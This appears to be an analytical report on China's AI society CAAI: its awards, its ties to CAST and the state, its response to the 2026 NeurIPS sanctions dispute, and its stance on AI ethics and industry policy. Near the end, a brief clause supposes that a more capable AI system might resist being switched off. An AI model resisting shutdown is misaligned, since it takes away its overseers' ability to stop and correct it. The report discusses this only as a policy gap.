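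The ceremony can still look official. In March 2025 CAAI held it during the annual Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event in Beijing, according to Harbin Engineering University's *Intelligent Systems* (2025). The top award for 2024 went to Xu Zongben, a mathematician at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU academician wins AI sector's highest national honor* (2025) notes that CAAI had by then dropped "highest" from the award's name. Xu was already a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the prize probably did more to confirm his reputation than to establish it.

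On 27 February 2026, CAAI announced its 2025 awards, which went to 116 projects and people. Harbin Institute of Technology won four project awards. With so many winners, the lower prizes are useful on a CV but not especially rare.

### What CAAI can do for a career

The awards probably matter most to younger researchers. In 2021, candidates for CAAI's young researchers' award had to be 35 or under and could not already hold one of the main state talent titles or grants for their age group. Winners could cite the award in their next application.

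CAAI can help researchers towards state honours later in their careers. According to Harbin Institute of Technology, the Wu Wenjun award carries the right to nominate candidates for the National Science and Technology Awards. Shanghai Jiao Tong University says CAAI can also recommend candidates for membership of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the highest honours for a Chinese scientist.

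CAAI also elects fellows under a scheme it started in 2017. Existing fellows nominate candidates, two commissions review the nominations, and CAAI publishes the names after a vote. Thirteen researchers joined in 2022, bringing the total to 111.

Together these powers give AI researchers good reason to stay on friendly terms with CAAI, especially if their university also uses its conference list. CAAI can use most of these powers without consulting CAST on each decision. But it can only put people forward for the most valuable honours, because the Academy elects its own members and the state decides who wins the national awards.

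## How far CAAI's positions on AI follow CAST and the state

CAAI's public positions on AI rarely differ from those of CAST or the government. CAST may tell CAAI what to say, CAAI may guess what CAST wants and say it unprompted, or CAAI's scientists may already hold the same views. All three would produce much the same public statements, so agreement alone is poor evidence of CAST's influence.

### What would tell the explanations apart

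The best evidence that CAST instructs CAAI would be a letter in which CAST tells it what position to take on AI, but no such letter is public. The remaining evidence is whether CAAI states its positions after CAST and the state do, whether it uses their wording, and whether it ever disagrees with them.

If CAAI takes a position before CAST or the government has stated one, it cannot be copying a public line, though it may have had private guidance. If it speaks a few days after a CAST notice, instruction is more plausible. A copied paragraph would be much stronger evidence that CAAI is following CAST or the state than a shared slogan, because Chinese officials, companies and universities all use the same slogans.

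Open disagreement with CAST or the state would be the most informative evidence, because a society that was following orders or trying to please its supervisor would avoid it. The lack of disagreement is harder to interpret, since scientists may stay quiet because they agree with a policy or because they are afraid to criticise it.

### Control or negotiation

Scholars of Chinese associations have debated a similar problem since the 1990s. In *China, Corporatism, and the East Asian Model* (1995), Jonathan Unger and Anita Chan described a system in which the state recognises one association for each sector and uses it to manage that sector. Kenneth Foster's *Embedded within State Agencies* (2002) supports a strong version of this view, based on fieldwork in the city of Yantai, where the business associations he studied worked largely as parts of the government agencies behind them.

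Tony Saich argued in *Negotiating the State* (2000) that formal rules are a poor guide to practice. He pointed to organisations, including the official China Family Planning Association, that used their closeness to the state to influence policy. In *Contingent Symbiosis and Civil Society in an Authoritarian State* (2011), Anthony Spires found that much weaker grassroots organisations in Guangdong could survive without registering if they made no political demands and local officials benefited from their work.

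Kang Xiaoguang and Han Heng take a position between the two camps in *Graduated Controls* (2008). They argue that the state controls each type of organisation according to how easily it could organise opposition and how useful its services are. A society of AI researchers is useful and unlikely to organise protests, so on their account the state would leave its academic work fairly free. CAST's rules do roughly that, while tightly controlling who leads the society.

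None of these studies covered CAAI. Most of their fieldwork took place before the Party's recent push to set up organisations inside societies, so their evidence may understate CAST's current control.

### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

A foundation registered in California runs NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences. On 23 March 2026, the organisers published a handbook that ruled out papers from institutions under US sanctions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on a personal blog, explains that they mistakenly linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several lists with different legal effects. Americans may not provide services to anyone on the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Another list, which includes Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, only restricts trading in companies' securities. The handbook therefore excluded more institutions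 than US law required.

CCF, the computing society that CAST also supervises, objected on 25 March. In a statement quoted in Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026), CCF asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not promptly correct the rule. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal to its members, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*. CAAI is not known to have made a statement on the dispute.

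CAST acted on 27 March, two days after CCF. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped accepting applications for travel funding to NeurIPS and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also stopped counting papers from NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects, but it would still recognise their academic influence if the relevant national societies evaluated them fairly.

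CAST's statement covers only its own funding and projects. It did not tell universities to ignore NeurIPS papers when they hire or promote people, though universities might have inferred that they should. Some accounts make these measures sound broader. The Star reported without qualification that CAST would no longer recognise the papers, and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* suggests that tenure reviews could suffer.

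The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the organisers apologised on 27 March and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. The revised rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, excludes only SDNs and anyone representing or affiliated with them. Yicai Global (2026) reported CAST's measures at 11:06 on 27 March. If that was Beijing time, it was still 26 March in the United States, so CAST probably acted before the apology.

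CAST kept its measures in place after the apology, according to The Wire China. The apology left some grounds for complaint, because the SDN list itself includes about 873 Chinese entities (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

CCF cannot have been copying CAST's public position on 25 March, because CAST had not yet announced one. CCF appealed to openness, inclusiveness, equality and cooperation in academic exchange, whereas CAST published a commentary on 26 or 27 March accusing the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. According to Tang, CAST also invoked scientific self-reliance and a "community with a shared future for mankind", both of which are state slogans. Both bodies complained about the politicisation of research, as almost any opponent of the rule would have done.

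CAST could still have encouraged CCF in private. CCF could also have expected CAST's approval without asking, since opposing American sanctions on Huawei carries little political risk in China. CCF had reacted similarly in 2019, when the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. IEEE backed down, so CCF had reason to think a boycott might work.

Many researchers who don't answer to CAST objected too. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive". A computer scientist at the National University of Singapore refused to review for the conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that a backlash was also under way among Chinese academics by the evening of 26 March. An AI-generated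 digest on the same page names two Tencent researchers who had turned down senior roles at NeurIPS.

CCF's members therefore probably agreed with CAST already, and CCF could speak quickly because it expected no objection from the bodies above it. This may not hold for CAAI, which has less experience than CCF with boycotts and conference rankings.

There is better evidence of anticipation among individual scientists. A former area chair, one of the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. The former chair, who spoke anonymously, was interviewed before the May deadline, so some of his peers may have changed their minds.

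Chinese participation was still high in December. NeurIPS opened in Sydney on 7 December, with other sites in Atlanta and Paris and close to 30,000 participants across the three. The United States and China sent the most, according to 网易's *投稿破 3 万、OpenAI 帮审稿* (2026). Main-track submissions rose by about 42% to 30,709. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was the first serving researcher from a mainland Chinese university or institute invited to speak at the main venue.

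These figures do not give the number of Chinese submissions, so growth in submissions from other countries could hide a partial boycott. But Chinese researchers have ignored official signals about conferences before. 雷峰网 reports that they sent over 60% of IJCAI's submissions in 2026 even though CCF had downgraded the conference.

CCF seems not to have carried out its threat against NeurIPS. SJTU's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, an undated copy of CCF's list of recommended conferences, puts NeurIPS in class A with a deadline in May 2026, but the copy may be older than the dispute.

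CAAI's own conference list could better show whether it follows CAST. An earlier edition put NeurIPS in class A, and CAST expressly left the evaluation of NeurIPS papers to national societies. It is unclear whether the edition of 5 December 2026 kept NeurIPS in class A. If it did, CAAI did not treat CAST's measures as a reason to downgrade the conference.

### AI ethics and safety

In 2018 CAAI set up an ethics committee under Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, and the committee set out to draft guidelines. This was before a national expert committee issued the government's first general principles on AI governance, in June 2019.

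CAAI therefore started first, but only after the State Council had called for ethical norms in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017. CAAI may have taken up the subject to be useful to the government. Chen may equally have taken it up because it interested him, as it did many AI researchers abroad at the time. It is unclear whether CAAI ever adopted guidelines in its own name.

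Chen's published work is more technical than a typical list of principles. In *人工智能中的封闭性和强封闭性* (2020), published in a journal that CAAI sponsors, he argued that existing AI methods work reliably only in "closed" settings, roughly those that a designer can describe completely with a finite model or cover with representative data. For practical use he added further conditions, including that a mistake must not be fatal. On this view, the way to make AI safe is to choose or build a suitable setting for it, such as a factory line rather than an open road.

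The expert committee's national norms, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, followed in September 2021. They have six basic requirements: human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and better ethical education. Chen's test is relevant mainly to controllability and trustworthiness. It is more specific than the norms about when a system is fit for use, but it has nothing comparable to their duties on fairness or privacy. The norms go further on human control, requiring that people be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control.

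CAST has also helped make binding rules. It was one of ten bodies that issued national measures on ethics review in science and technology, which have been in force since December 2023. The measures require a second review by outside experts for some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry safety or health risks. If CAAI's ethics work follows these measures, it follows both CAST and the state, and comparing texts could not show which of them CAAI was following.

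CAST's president, Wang Guangqian, made its most prominent recent statement on the subject in October 2026, in his opening speech at a meeting of the International Science Council in Beijing. He called for "responsible AI", sound rules on research ethics and a narrower digital divide, according to Guangming Online. The expert committee had used the same Chinese phrase, 发展负责任的人工智能, as the subtitle of its 2019 principles. The phrase is also common in international debates, so CAAI could use it without borrowing from CAST or the committee.

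The meeting produced the Beijing Science Declaration, which came out on 21 October. CAST co-hosted the event, but scientists and policymakers from many countries contributed to the text, so it is not simply a CAST position. China News Service's *《北京科学宣言》发布* (2026) lists its five measures on AI:

- common norms for using AI in research, so that results are authentic, reproducible and traceable
- research uses of AI that serve human welfare and do not create new digital divides
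- shared rules to keep AI safe, fair, transparent, explainable and accountable, and to prevent misuse
- governance based on scientific evidence, with social scientists involved from the start
- more international cooperation through training and the exchange of knowledge.

Like the 2021 norms, the declaration addresses welfare, fairness and accountability. But it deals mostly with AI as a research tool, and none of the five measures mentions loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It is weaker on this point than the norms, which were issued five years earlier.

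Other official Chinese documents are more explicit about loss of control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, includes preventing it among its principles. CAAI could therefore discuss the subject without departing from state policy. Speakers may well have raised it at the forum on large-model safety at CAAI's congress in December 2026. But CAAI has no known position on loss of control or on extreme risks such as human extinction. Chen's condition that mistakes must not be fatal concerns ordinary failures in use, and developers could meet it without considering whether a more capable system might resist being switched off.

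If CAAI has taken no position on the risk, its leaders may think the risk is remote, or may prefer to leave it to the bodies that write safety standards. An instruction to stay silent is not an obvious explanation, because the state has already taken a position.

### Industry and AI Plus

AI Plus is the state programme to spread AI through industry and public services. The government announced it in March 2024, and the State Council published detailed guidelines in August 2025. CAAI's president, Dai Qionghai, gave speeches on similar themes before and after the guidelines were published.

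In July 2025, Dai gave a keynote at CAST's annual meeting in Beijing. China Daily's *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (2025) identifies him as head of CAAI and a dean at Tsinghua. He called AI a crucial strategic technology and described a shift from horizontal to vertical development, with more mature technologies that would strengthen China's competitive position. These views fit the AI Plus programme well. Dai spoke a month before the programme's guidelines came out, but the programme was already more than a year old, so the timing is not much evidence of independence.

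Much of Dai's speech was about his own field. He discussed sensors, computer vision and the microscopes that neuroscientists need to study the brain, and he showed a humanoid robot that could do a somersault but failed to put objects on a table when something was in the way. He was probably speaking here as a Tsinghua professor who works on imaging. His comments on national competition better fit his role as head of a national society, but nothing in the report suggests that CAAI's council had approved them.

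Dai also dismissed worries about AI replacing people, saying that large language models could not make decisions autonomously and relied heavily on human input. That reasoning is now outdated. In the NeurIPS talk, Liu described 300 AI agents that worked together for two months on the later stages of training a model with about 400 billion parameters, according to 网易.

Dai was also more relaxed about jobs than the State Council, whose August 2025 guidelines called for assessments of AI's risks to employment and measures to reduce its impact. The guidelines came later, and Dai was not criticising policy. But his optimism seems to have been his own, since an official script would probably have included some reassurance about jobs.

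Dai's speech in September 2026 is easier to attribute to CAAI, because he gave it as president at the society's own industry summit in Shenzhen. He said that a technology's vitality depends on whether it can solve real problems and create real value, and described AI's spread into manufacturing, medicine, education, transport and energy. He also described progress from large models to agents and then to robots, which is harder to reconcile with his earlier claim that AI depends on human input.

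The explicit references to AI Plus in 孙's report come from the reporter and the officials who spoke at the summit. The report does not quote Dai using the phrase. He may have used it elsewhere in the speech, but his argument did not depend on it.

CAAI has its own reasons to favour industrial uses of AI, since it has corporate members and aims this summit at companies. This audience would welcome a president saying that AI should solve practical problems, whatever CAST thought. Self-interest and existing agreement with CAST's views therefore explain Dai's speeches at least as well as instructions from CAST do.

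### Has CAAI ever disagreed?

Neither CAAI nor any officer speaking for it is known to have publicly opposed a national policy on AI. Its members may well criticise draft policies in private, as scientists on advisory committees do in most countries, but there would be little public record of this.

CAAI has, however, asked the state for things the state had not yet decided to provide. One was first-level status for "intelligent science and technology", which the government granted in its 2022 catalogue of graduate disciplines, thirteen years after CAAI proposed it. Universities and other scientists also wanted the change, and AI had become far more important in the meantime, so CAAI was not solely responsible. But CAAI took this position long before the state did, which is closer to the negotiation Saich describes than to the associations inside government agencies that Foster describes.
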